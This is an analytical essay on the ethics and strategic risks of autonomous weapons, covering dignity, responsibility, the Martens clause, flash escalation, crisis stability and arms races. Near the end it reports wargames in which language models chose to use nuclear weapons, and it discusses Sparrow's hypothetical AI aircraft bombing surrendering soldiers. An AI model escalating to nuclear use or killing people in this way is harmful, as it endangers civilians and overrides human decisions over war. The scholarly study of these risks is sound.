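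The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objects that people under bombardment do not care whether a pilot or a robot releases the bomb. Lim is not convinced, because people can suffer an indignity without knowing it. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man lives happily in a town that is secretly a television set, and his audience still humiliates him. Birnbacher accepts, however, that autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity by filling them with dread. Amanda Sharkey reports that he attributes this dread partly to the weapons' unpredictability and their poor ability to tell civilians from fighters. This version of the dignity argument therefore depends on how well the weapons perform, since accurate and predictable weapons should cause less dread.

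Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, tries to answer Heyns's version of the objection without denying that killing by machine can insult the victims. He compares two robots. One kills disease-carrying rats, and hardly anyone minds. The other kills people just as accurately, and many of us feel that its users have treated human beings as vermin. Kahn grants for the sake of argument that this contempt violates dignity, but he thinks other violations are worse. Torture, rape and enslavement violate what he calls basic dignity, because they damage a person's ability to live a self-directed life. He thinks failing to protect civilians as well as possible probably violates it too, since it gets people killed who chose not to fight. Expressing contempt for enemy soldiers does not violate basic dignity, so he concludes that protecting civilians comes first.

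Kahn tests this objection with the case of an officer in a just war who has to capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, while an advanced autonomous weapon would reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if capturing the position would also stop the enemy from committing atrocities. He reaches the same conclusion when a disciplined company is available but the weapon is still more accurate.

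Civilians would probably prefer the more accurate weapon, but the alleged insult falls mainly on the enemy soldiers it attacks on purpose, and its accuracy doesn't help them unless they are wounded or trying to surrender. Kahn is asking one group to bear an indignity for the safety of another. That may be justified, but an appeal to what victims want is not enough to justify it. Kahn also gives his officer only two options. Amanda Sharkey points out that the sensors and software that reduce civilian casualties could inform a human commander instead. Having a person decide whether to fire would keep much of the accuracy and avoid the insult, provided the radio link holds and there is time to decide.

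The dignity argument hardly applies to a weapon that only shoots down missiles, which is one reason some proposals would ban only weapons that target people.

### The chance to refuse

Leveringhaus rejects the dignity argument, but he thinks people lose the chance to spare an enemy when a machine carries out the attack. Soldiers have often declined to shoot at an enemy, even under orders. A sniper may notice that the sentry in his sights is very young, or is reading a letter, and leave him alone. An autonomous weapon attacks once it has selected a target, so the people who launched it can no longer make that choice.

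The sentry has no right to this mercy, and killing him would be lawful. But Leveringhaus argues that killing can be permissible and still undesirable, particularly in war, where most combatants die because they were in the wrong place. The comparison with high-altitude bombing weakens this argument less than it weakens the dignity argument, because the bomber's pilot still has to press the button and can refuse. An operator who has only a second or two to stop a supervised weapon has almost no chance to refuse, and Leveringhaus accepts that his argument then counts against that weapon too.

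Leveringhaus does not claim that this settles the matter. Since nobody owes the sentry mercy, a large enough reduction in deaths could outweigh the loss of that chance, though he puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons. Someone who believes that killing by machine violates dignity, and that no number of lives saved can justify it, cannot accept this exchange.

Soldiers can refuse unlawful orders. In his 2013 report to the United Nations, Heyns questioned whether robots could distinguish legal orders from illegal ones. If a government orders a platoon to fire into a crowd of protesters, some of the soldiers may lower their rifles. An autonomous weapon would hold fire only if its designers had built in a check, which the same government might be able to remove. Soldiers don't reliably refuse, as the history of massacres shows, but the need to persuade hundreds of them is an obstacle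 for a ruler that machines would remove.

### Responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the best-known application of the idea to war. He imagines an aircraft under the control of a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no malfunction and no confusion about its orders. The machine knew that the soldiers were surrendering, and perhaps calculated that guarding them as prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge here, and argues in outline:

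1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it typically causes.
2. Nobody can fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon decides to do, whether designer, commander or machine.
3. Therefore an army may not use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow supports the first premise by appeal to respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he writes, we treat them like vermin. He thinks their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for their deaths and what that person's reasons were. He also argues on practical grounds that if nobody were responsible, nobody could be prosecuted for war crimes, and soldiers would have less reason to avoid committing them. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some individual accidents, but he objects to any means of fighting that makes such cases typical. He thinks anti-personnel mines are already one such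 means, since the person who lays a mine doesn't decide who will step on it.

The second premise rests on Sparrow's argument that if an agent acts on its own ends, we cannot hold anyone else responsible for what it does. On this view, the more a machine makes its own decisions, the less we can blame its programmers or the officer who sent it. Blaming the machine seems pointless, because it is hard to see how anyone could punish it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

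Sparrow had in mind machines much more capable than those armies use now. He describes systems that act on something like beliefs, desires and values and revise them through experience, and he says that ordinary "fire and forget" weapons raise no new ethical question. His argument faces a dilemma, because a machine that really acts for its own reasons may itself be responsible, while one that does not is a complicated tool whose users are responsible for it, as they are for other tools. Sparrow answers that advanced machines will probably fall into a grey area, autonomous enough to excuse their users and yet unfit for blame. Today's weapons are not in that area, so anyone who applies his argument to a drone that hunts for vehicles has to rely on the simpler claim that its users cannot foresee everything it will do.

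Leveringhaus replies that this excuses the users far too easily. They may not know what the weapon will do, but they know it may do something unexpected, and they impose this risk on everyone in the area. Suppose tests show that a weapon wrongly attacks about one in every 100 civilian vehicles it meets, and a colonel sends it into a district where it will meet 500. She should expect about five wrongful attacks and cannot claim to be surprised when they happen. If nobody has measured the error rate, she is reckless to send it there. A full moral gap remains only where the weapon does something that careful testing gave no reason to expect.

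However, the law leaves a wider gap in responsibility than morality does. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A soldier who deliberately shot the same people would be a murderer, but the colonel was careless, so a court might acquit her even if most of us thought her partly to blame. Leveringhaus notes that states can at least pay for the damage, as the United States did after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and shot Afghan civilians.

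Two other proposals would assign responsibility in advance. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, relies on the chain of command, in which people at several levels already share responsibility for what a unit does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high enough standing could sign a "blank check" accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. Prosecutors and relatives would then have someone to hold responsible. But a minister who resigns over a subordinate's crime has not committed it, and relatives who want to know who chose to kill their son would still have no answer.

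Lim endorses an argument that people already tolerate such gaps in responsibility in civilian life when the risk is low enough. On this view, the responsibility argument may depend on how well the technology works. Sparrow's own condition, that it must be "typically impossible" to hold someone responsible, also supports this, because the gap narrows as a weapon becomes more predictable. Greater accuracy alone might not narrow it, because a weapon that learns could make fewer mistakes than an older model but make them in stranger circumstances that its users are less able to foresee. Records might help, since Heyns observed in the same 2013 report that robots can leave a digital trail, which could make their actions easier to scrutinise than those of soldiers.

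The Holy See's objection to autonomous weapons also concerns responsibility, but it does not depend on the risk that no one will be held accountable. In a 2018 statement to the CCW's expert group, made under Pope Francis, its delegation argued that legal systems treat people as subjects whom courts can punish for wrongdoing and order to repair the damage, because people are free and rational. An autonomous system has no intentions and only carries out algorithms, so the Holy See found weapons that "hide the accountable and responsible subject" unacceptable. A colonel who publicly took responsibility for her weapon would answer part of this objection, but not the complaint that no free and rational being intended the particular death.

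### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) noticed that many objections to autonomous weapons would also condemn driverless cars, and looked for one that would not. They began with the traditional doctrine that a state must go to war for the right reasons. Defending a neighbour from invasion is not enough if the real aim is to seize its oil. They extended this requirement from the decision to start a war to each decision to kill in it. Thomas Nagel and Asaro had expressed similar ideas, although traditional just war theory does not demand this of individual soldiers. The argument can then be put as follows:

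1. Whoever decides in war that someone is to die must decide for the right moral reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot act for moral reasons.
3. Therefore nobody should let an autonomous weapon decide that someone is to die.

Their main example, quoted at length in Dombrovszki's *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), is a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself from invasion. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but their suffering gives him no reason to hold back. He likes following orders, so he kills many enemy soldiers while obeying the rules of distinction and proportionality. Anyone who thinks it wrong to send this man to war should think it equally wrong to send a machine.

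Since the sociopath kills only lawful targets, the example separates reasons from accuracy more cleanly than the dignity and responsibility arguments do. What our unease about him shows is less certain. In real life, a man who does not care about suffering is dangerous because his orders might change or nobody might be watching. We may still fear this even though the man in the example always obeys the rules. If that fear causes our unease, we are worried about reliability.

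The first premise is also very demanding. Soldiers kill from fear, hatred, ambition and loyalty to their friends, often with no thought for the justice of the war. If a soldier shoots an enemy gunner who is about to shell a village, and does it only to win a medal, we may think badly of him, but few would say that he should have held his fire. Leveringhaus explains the disagreement by distinguishing two traditions in the ethics of killing. One focuses on the killer's intentions, and the other on whether the target has made himself liable to attack. On the second view, the gunner's threat to the village justifies killing him, and neither the soldier's motives nor a machine's lack of motives changes that.

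Purves and his colleagues could reply that the soldier was at least able to act for better reasons. He might have seen that the gunner had stopped firing and cared about that. This reply makes the argument more plausible but brings it close to Leveringhaus's point about the chance to refuse, and Leveringhaus thinks that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of that chance.

Dombrovszki argues that the objection also applies to driverless cars, because they too may have to make life-and-death decisions, for example when a crash is unavoidable and the software must choose whom to hit. If we accept such cars without asking whether they act for moral reasons, he thinks we cannot fairly ask it of weapons. But the analogy is incomplete, because a carmaker wants its cars never to face this choice, whereas an army buys some weapons to kill people, and it seems reasonable to ask more of someone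 who kills on purpose.

Purves and his colleagues' second argument was that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to rules that a machine could follow. This is a prediction that machines will get moral questions wrong, so it depends on how well they perform. Machine learning has also weakened the argument, because a program can now learn from examples of human judgement. Such a program would still need to be tested to see whether it judges well in new situations.

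Some defenders of autonomous weapons reject both arguments by denying that the machine decides anything. Renic and Schwarz report in *Crimes of Dispassion* that the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller holds that autonomous weapons "simply execute the targeting rules that humans have programmed into them". On this view, the relevant reasons are those of the people who set the rules, just as the relevant reasons for firing a mortar shell are those of the people who fire it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects both Sparrow's argument and the argument from right reasons, and concludes that the weapons pose no moral problem in principle.

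Leveringhaus takes a middle position. An officer who sends a weapon to attack enemy soldiers decides that soldiers will die, and the weapon selects which ones. In his view, that selection is morally no different from where a shell happens to fall. This seems right where everyone in range is plainly a lawful target, but wrong in a town, where the weapon must also identify who is a fighter. A gunner has to make that judgement before he fires a shell. An officer who leaves it to the weapon has delegated it, whatever we call the machine's part in it. Renic and Schwarz add that a trained system's behaviour depends partly on patterns in data that nobody chose to make into rules.

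### Cold killing

Defenders often point out that machines feel no anger, panic or desire for revenge, and Heyns himself accepted that robots would not rape. Renic and Schwarz reply that this covers only one kind of atrocity. Some of the worst killing in history was done coldly, by people who sorted their victims into categories and killed them efficiently. Renic and Schwarz fear that autonomous weapons will reduce crimes of passion but increase this systematic killing.

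Renic and Schwarz use historical examples that differ greatly in scale and purpose. In the Second Boer War, British forces cleared the countryside in systematic drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of enemies killed, captured or wounded. The Nazi camps marked each prisoner with a coloured triangle for a category such as Jew, criminal or political prisoner. In Vietnam, American commanders under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by body count, which gave soldiers a reason to count any dead Vietnamese as an enemy. Renic and Schwarz use the extreme cases to identify a process that also occurs in milder forms, and they say they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide.

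They rely on Herbert Kelman's study of how people come to take part in mass violence. Kelman identified three conditions that weaken moral restraint. Authorization by someone in authority makes those who carry out the violence feel that the decision was not theirs. Routinization breaks the work into small repeated tasks, which leaves few moments to stop and ask whether it is right. Dehumanization removes the victims from the group to whom moral rules apply.

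Autonomous weapons could strengthen each of these. Operators tend to defer to a computer whose workings they do not understand, so they come to treat it as a kind of authority. Supervising its attacks becomes routine work, with seconds for each one. The system identifies the target as an object that fits a statistical pattern, which may have little to do with who he is or what he intends. The American drone campaign showed some of these effects with human pilots. Targeting standards fell as the strikes became routine, according to Renic and Schwarz, and Barack Obama said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

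This reasoning answers the point that soldiers kill for bad reasons. Replacing an angry soldier with a machine that feels no anger is an improvement only if the people who write its target list behave well, and the history gives reason to doubt that they will. The reasoning is weaker as a case against autonomy in particular. Humans did the killing in all of these examples, often at close range, so the examples show that an organisation can kill coldly without autonomous weapons. We can only guess how much worse the weapons would make such killing.

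Renic and Schwarz see their argument as a defence of human dignity, which they think is violated by how people are made targets and not by the wounds, since a remotely piloted drone with the same missile would inflict those too. But one of their reasons is that machines cannot recognise everything that determines whether a person is liable to attack, especially in cities and in counter-terrorism. That reason is about performance, so a better machine would weaken it. The claim that efficient killing wears down restraint among the people who run the system does not depend on the machine performing badly, because the better the weapon works, the easier it becomes to stop thinking about the killing.

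### Judgements that the law leaves to people

Asaro's case against autonomous weapons is legal as well as moral. He argues that international humanitarian law presupposes human combatants, because its rules need interpretation in a way that the rules of chess do not. One example is how to decide whether a civilian has taken a direct part in hostilities and so lost protection. ICRC guidance sets three conditions. The person's conduct must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to do so in support of one side against the other. A woman who carries food to fighters may fail the second condition, and a man who shoots a soldier in a private quarrel may fail the third. Proportionality is vaguer still. Heyns's 2013 report notes that the prevailing interpretations appeal to "common sense", "good faith" and the standard of a reasonable military commander.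 In outline, the argument is:

1. The law permits an attack only if someone has judged that it meets these standards.
2. Only a person can make the kind of judgement that the law requires.
3. An autonomous weapon attacks particular targets that no person has judged.
4. Therefore using an autonomous weapon is unlawful.

If the second premise means only that machines would get the answers wrong, it repeats the reliability objection. To be a separate objection, it has to mean that the law requires a person to make the judgment, so a correct answer from a machine would not count. Similarly, a program that predicted every verdict correctly would still not be a judge, because a defendant is entitled to have a person hear the evidence and reach an opinion. Asaro makes this comparison when he says that justice involves a human duty to deliberate. But enemy soldiers are not entitled to a hearing.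 A gunner may lawfully shell a trench without considering each man in it, so the comparison with courts is weaker for combatants than for civilians whose status is in doubt.

Defenders usually dispute the third premise. They argue that the officer who launches the weapon can make the legal judgement in advance, by choosing an area, a period and a type of target for which any attack would be lawful. Some experts whom Heyns cites would, at least at first, have commanders weigh proportionality and machines handle other parts of the attack. The case for judging in advance is convincing for an hour's search for submarines in an empty stretch of sea, but less so as the search grows longer or moves closer to civilians. Aurel Sari's 2026 argument that nobody can finish verifying a target before the weapon has found it also counts against it. Heyns also mentions that if robots could obey the law better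 than soldiers, states might have a duty to use them. Some human rights groups have similarly argued that armies with "smart" bombs should use them instead of less accurate ones.

Asaro proposes that states update the law with an explicit prohibition and a principle that taking a human life requires an informed human judgement. The proposal suggests that existing law is not clear enough on this point. Critics who believe the law is already clear often cite the Martens clause.

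### The Martens clause

The Martens Clause is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, and a modern version appears in Article 1 of the First Additional Protocol. In cases that no treaty covers, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of principles derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Critics argue that if letting machines decide to kill offends against humanity and the public conscience, it is already unlawful, even though no treaty bans it.

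Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal force. On a cautious reading, it is only a reminder that a practice is not lawful merely because no treaty mentions it, and a guide to interpreting other rules. On a bolder reading, the clause alone can make a weapon unlawful. Defenders of autonomous weapons can also argue that there is no gap for the clause to fill, because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to these weapons. Critics answer that those rules limit whom an attacker may harm but do not cover whether a machine may make that choice.

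Someone also has to establish what the public conscience dictates. Opinion surveys offer some evidence, and critics can also point to many declarations. Germany told the CCW in 2014 that even in war, human beings must not become "simple objects of machine action". In 2015, nearly 4,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics and more than 22,000 other people signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. By 2018, 26 states supported a ban. In 2019, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant".

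The people who made such declarations did not necessarily share the same objection. Some may have feared malfunctions or an arms race, and would have changed their minds if those dangers had been removed. The language of dignity is also not equally common everywhere. Deane-Peter Baker observes in The Strategy Bridge that China's written submissions to the CCW's expert group contained essentially every objection on the ICRC's list except the one about dignity. He also quotes the historian of philosophy Remy Debes, who found that before 1850 hardly anyone used the English word "dignity" to mean a worth that all human beings have without earning it.

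A moral idea can be recent and still be right, such as the idea that slavery violates human dignity. But Leveringhaus warns against using revulsion as a guide to ethics, because people feel disgust at harmless things and none at some very harmful ones. A lawyer who relies on the Martens Clause therefore has to show that the public conscience reflects considered judgement and not only revulsion at the term "killer robot".

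The appeal to conscience also depends partly on how well the weapons perform. If autonomous weapons fought in several wars and killed far fewer civilians than soldiers had, many people might come to accept them, and the dictates of public conscience would change. Heyns would presumably say that the public had become used to something wrong. But he could no longer cite its conscience as evidence and would have to rely on the principles of humanity, which brings the argument back to dignity.

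## The objection that the weapons make war more likely or worse

When the computer scientist Stuart Russell prepared to address the CCW in 2015, he doubted that moral arguments would sway the governments that mattered, because they distrusted one another's morals. He decided to appeal to their self-interest instead. As he recounts in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he thought the weapons would be a disaster for international security, including that of the countries he was addressing.

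Critics who raise this objection fear that, even if the weapons work, battles will start too fast for anyone to stop and leaders will go to war more readily when no soldiers are at risk. They also fear that the weapons will spread to almost anyone who wants them and that a few people will be able to kill a great many.

Remotely controlled weapons have some of these effects too. In a talk summarised on GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the political scientist Horowitz concentrated on how autonomy might change the speed at which weapons operate and how much control people have over choices in battle. A danger that depends on neither is a poor objection to autonomy, though it may be a good objection to drones.

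### Battles too fast to stop

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine a severe crisis in which two states have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. Neither state can have its swarm wait for orders, because the side that waits may lose its drones before using them. The software on each side must therefore respond to any sign of attack within a split second, even if the sign is only sunlight that looks like a rocket's flame.

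The danger exists even without a false alarm. If a nervous lieutenant really does fire a rocket, both swarms could assess the situation correctly, respond as their owners intended, and still turn a single shot into a battle before either government knew about it.

Altmann and Sauer point out that civilian software already behaves like this. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until they had raised the listed price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-frequency trading programs helped drive down American share prices sharply within minutes, until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that the military equivalent would be a "flash war". Scharre sees no good way for two states at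 war to call a timeout, because nobody has the authority over them that a stock exchange has over its traders.

The comparison with share trading exaggerates how fast a war can move. Shares change hands in milliseconds, but the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone that flies at about 90 miles an hour, needs 40 seconds to cover a mile. Machines would also need command of far larger forces than a swarm to turn a border clash into a general war without anyone deciding on it. A flash battle is therefore more plausible than a flash war. It could still be very dangerous, because a government might have to decide what to do next while its ships are on fire and some of its radars are destroyed.

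Scharre also doubts that autonomy would have made the Cuban Missile Crisis safer. A commander can tell a ship's captain to defend himself but not to start a war. The captain may not know exactly what that means, but he can use his judgement as events unfold, whereas a programmer has to decide beforehand what the machine will do. Scharre accepts that AI systems may one day understand the consequences of their actions as people do, but he would rather not rely on it. A remote pilot could follow the same order a captain is given, so this danger does come from autonomy.

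### When striking first looks safer

Autonomous weapons could lead to a war that nobody wanted, but they could also give leaders a reason to start one deliberately. They could do this by weakening crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a confrontation gains enough from striking first to want to do so.

Suppose a leader must decide at once whether to attack a rival, and she rates how badly each outcome would hurt her country. If the rival is not attacking, she rates striking at 50, because it would start a needless war, and waiting at 0. If the rival is attacking, she rates striking first at 80 and being struck first at 100.

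Let *p* be the chance she gives that the rival is attacking. The average loss is 50(1 − *p*) + 80*p*, or 50 + 30*p*, if she strikes, and 100*p* if she waits. Striking has the smaller average loss when 100*p* is greater than 50 + 30*p*, which means *p* is above 50/70, or about 71%.

Now suppose she acquires a fast swarm that could destroy much of the attacking force before it moves, so that she would lose only 50 by striking first, whatever the rival is doing. Striking is then better than waiting once *p* passes 50%. If she thinks there is a 60% chance of attack, she would have waited before but now strikes, even though neither her opinion of the rival nor the rival's plans have changed.

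Other changes to the costs also move the threshold:

| Situation | Strike, rival not attacking | Strike, rival attacking | Be struck first | Striking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 80 | 100 | 71% |
| Faster weapons | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Needless war costs less | 30 | 80 | 100 | 60% |
| Both of these changes | 30 | 50 | 100 | 38% |
| Forces that survive a first strike | 50 | 80 | 85 | 91% |

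The numbers are invented, and only the direction of the changes matters. The rival can do the same arithmetic, and if he knows that her threshold has fallen, he has more reason to expect an attack and therefore to launch his own.

The calculation leaves out what may be the most valuable option, waiting a few minutes to learn more. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, later said he had thought the odds were about even. At even odds, the table's starting values favor waiting, but with faster weapons the expected losses from striking and waiting are equal. Petrov was deciding what to report, not whether to launch, but he had time to call the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and to reflect that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles. He reported a malfunction. Altmann and Sauer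 fear that armies that prize speed will give up these chances to check.

Altmann and Sauer think swarms would make a first strike tempting for three reasons that reinforce one another. The attacker risks no soldiers, the drones can be cheap and disposable, and a defender would struggle to stop an attack from many directions at once. A small drone carries at most a few hundred grams of explosive, but that could be enough to wreck an antenna or kill a political leader. But they add that swarms cannot set each other off if only one side has them.

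Tamburrini worries about the worst case, an attack on a country's nuclear forces. A state confident that it could still retaliate has little reason to launch early, as the table's last row shows, but it might lose that confidence if drones could follow its mobile missile launchers or submarines. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* raises the possibility that a group of submarine-hunting machines might provoke the captain of a missile submarine to fire his missiles before he lost them.

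Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers a disarming strike much harder than it sounds. An attacker would have to find every mobile launcher in a large country at once and hit each one before it drove away. At sea, small underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and watching even a known chokepoint would take an enormous number of sensors. These are good reasons to doubt that a disarming strike would succeed, but in a crisis a government may act merely because it suspects its submarines are exposed.

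Autonomy is only part of this problem. Better sensors and accurate missiles would threaten the launchers on land even if a person approved every shot. But a machine that hunts submarines would have to make more of its own decisions, because a radio link is hard to maintain under water.

### What wargames have found

No two states have faced each other in a crisis with autonomous swarms, so researchers use wargames, in which players act as governments or commanders and respond to one another's moves. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, drew on a wargame in which the forces included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Some players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve.

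Such a signal is risky because it works by giving up some control. The enemy may also miss it, since a drone looks the same from outside whichever setting it is on. Wong and her colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially an opponent's attempt to de-escalate.

They called their study exploratory. One game can show that a route to escalation is plausible, but not how often states would take it or whether the same players would have escalated with crewed ships.

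*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a larger game in which 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The American side had a new AI weapon that either fired automatically or only helped with targeting, and that later misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The paper mainly compares the experts' choices with those of language models. Because the second stage of the crisis begins with an accident, the game is more useful for studying how people respond to a malfunction than for testing whether weapons that work cause crises.

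Other recent games have put language models in charge of whole countries. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, cite Kenneth Payne's finding that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations. They ran their own game, in which two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own aims, and again after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its terms.

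League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move instead of choosing from a menu as Payne's did, so they cannot say whether the goals or the format caused the difference in results. Repeating a game a thousand times with one model would not solve the problem, because every run would share that model's biases. Both sets of results concern machines that decide whether to go to war. A drone that hunts radar trucks makes no such decision, so Payne's 95% is not evidence that autonomous weapons would cause a nuclear war.

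Horowitz judged in 2026 that there was not yet enough evidence to tell whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely, because armed forces had barely begun to use it in nuclear systems. The argument that conflicts could escalate at machine speed rests mostly on reasoning and analogies such as the flash crash.

### Whether states would keep people in charge

Horowitz suggests that states would avoid the worst of these dangers because armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control. An army gains nothing from a system that starts a war its government did not choose. Leaders also dislike giving up options in a crisis. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control such weapons.

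Some automation might even help, because software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give a president more time to think. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) accept this in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* but warn that the need to fight at machine speed, and people's tendency to trust machines too much, could make unintended escalation more likely.

Self-interest is a weaker protection outside the nuclear forces. The promises about human control of nuclear weapons do not cover swarms of conventional drones, and NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's own warning that conventional autonomy might pose a large risk to crisis stability. A country that fights at machine speed may win or lose faster. Fear of a sudden defeat could lead a government to let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to launch them on the first warning of an attack.

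Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that America would not delegate lethal decisions to machines except where events moved faster than people could react. He conceded that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would have to decide how to respond. Each side could prefer to keep people in charge but still give up that control because it expected the other to do so.

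Horowitz argues that a government confident of its ability to retaliate has little need for dangerous automation, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may want it. Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, gives this argument some support. According to most accounts, it would pass on the authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the General Staff. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

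### War without soldiers at risk

Voters' and generals' reluctance to lose soldiers may prevent some wars. Altmann and Sauer argue that uncrewed weapons weaken this reluctance, especially in democracies. In the crisis calculation, this corresponds to reducing the loss from a needless war from 50 to 30, which lowers the threshold from 71% to 60%.

Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, replies that things other than the risk of casualties already prevent most wars. The United States could probably bomb Barbados or Grenada into surrender without losing anyone, and its reasons for not doing so have nothing to do with casualties. He also says that Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses. But the Russian example shows only that losses failed to end a war that had already begun. The prospect of losses might still have deterred other wars.

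Wood also notes that body armour and field hospitals reduce casualties, yet nobody wants to ban them on the grounds that they might make war more attractive. The parallel is fair but limited, because armour and hospitals protect soldiers who are already in the war, whereas an autonomous weapon can remove the need to send them.

Wood's strongest example is Rwanda, where at least 500,000 people died in about 100 days in 1994. Outside forces could have saved many of them. Wood blames their absence on the deaths of nineteen American servicemen in Somalia the year before, which had destroyed the political will for such missions. He thinks governments might have acted if they could have sent machines. The example helps his case, but it also supports the critics' claim that fear of casualties keeps armies at home. The remaining dispute is over which wars would become easier to start. Wood expects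 them to be almost exclusively humanitarian interventions. That seems optimistic, because a government planning a conquest may also worry about losing soldiers.

Russell has a different answer to the hope that robot armies could fight without bloodshed. He says countries willing to settle a war that way could settle it by playing tiddlywinks. He thinks real wars end when death and destruction become intolerable to at least one side. If machines do the fighting, civilians may have to suffer that destruction before either side gives in.

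Bogosian points out in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* that this part of the objection applies almost equally to remote control. A pilot who flies a drone over Yemen from Nevada does not risk dying there. Autonomy makes a difference only where remote control fails, for example because the enemy jams the link or the army has too few pilots.

Bogosian also tried to calculate the overall effect on casualties. He assumed that half of all war casualties are civilians. Robots would then increase total casualties only if governments regarded the difference between losing soldiers and losing equivalent machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. He concluded that total casualties could rise or fall. His estimate depends on how much governments mind losing soldiers, which probably varies a lot between countries and wars.

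### Lost drones and lost crews

Bogosian also thinks machines could make a crisis easier to end, because a state can pay for a destroyed drone but cannot bring back a dead pilot.

Some incidents suggest that states respond less forcefully to the loss of an unmanned aircraft than to the loss of a crewed one. Horowitz noted in the journal Daedalus that in 2015 Pakistan shot down an Indian drone in Kashmir and Turkey shot down a drone near its border with Syria. Neither incident led to a war. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian bomber in the same border area that November, one of the pilots died and Russia imposed economic sanctions. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

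These are only a few cases, and the governments involved had many other reasons for restraint. The aircraft were remotely operated, so the cases are evidence about uncrewed aircraft, not about machines that choose their own targets. An autonomous drone that fired back at the Iranian battery might have killed the battery's crew and made restraint much harder for both governments.

A drone's low value can also encourage people to shoot at it. If states expect a shootdown to have mild consequences, they may shoot down more drones and send more of them into disputed airspace, so there could be more incidents even though each is less dangerous. Wong and her colleagues at RAND concluded that crewed systems might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. An opponent believes the threat partly because the state making it has put its own soldiers at risk.

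Wood suggests that autonomous weapons could be an alternative to war. NATO countries have sent arms to Ukraine but no combat units, because fighting Russian forces directly might lead to a much larger war. He argues that advanced autonomous systems could give Ukraine some of the help that NATO troops would have given, and would need few Ukrainian operators. This is plausible for a country short of soldiers, but the idea relies on the enemy seeing the use of machines as far less hostile than the use of troops. The RAND game gives some reason to doubt that. It suggested that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment, in which case a rival might not see sending machines as a milder step.

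### Arms races and armed groups

Russia, China and the United States may each build autonomous weapons mainly because they expect the others to. Scharre calls the result an arms race in speed. When one country builds a faster weapon, its rivals are under pressure to react faster too, even if their machines make worse decisions than people would. All of them could spend heavily and end up no better protected, with less time to think in a crisis.

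Altmann and Sauer think this arms race would be harder to contain than earlier ones because much of the technology is civilian and the crucial part is software. Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium and large, specialised factories, which other states can watch for and try to block. But a country that already has armed drones could make them autonomous by adding software, which it could copy or steal. Suitable hardware is also getting cheaper. By 2017, the price of the laser sensors used in self-driving cars had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars.

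By Altmann and Sauer's count, the number of countries developing armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. Hamas, Hizbullah and Islamic State had also used armed drones. A professional army might spend years making an autonomous version reliable enough to satisfy its lawyers, but a terrorist group would not need to, since it may be content to hit anyone in the area. Strict reliability tests could therefore delay careful states but do little to stop reckless ones.

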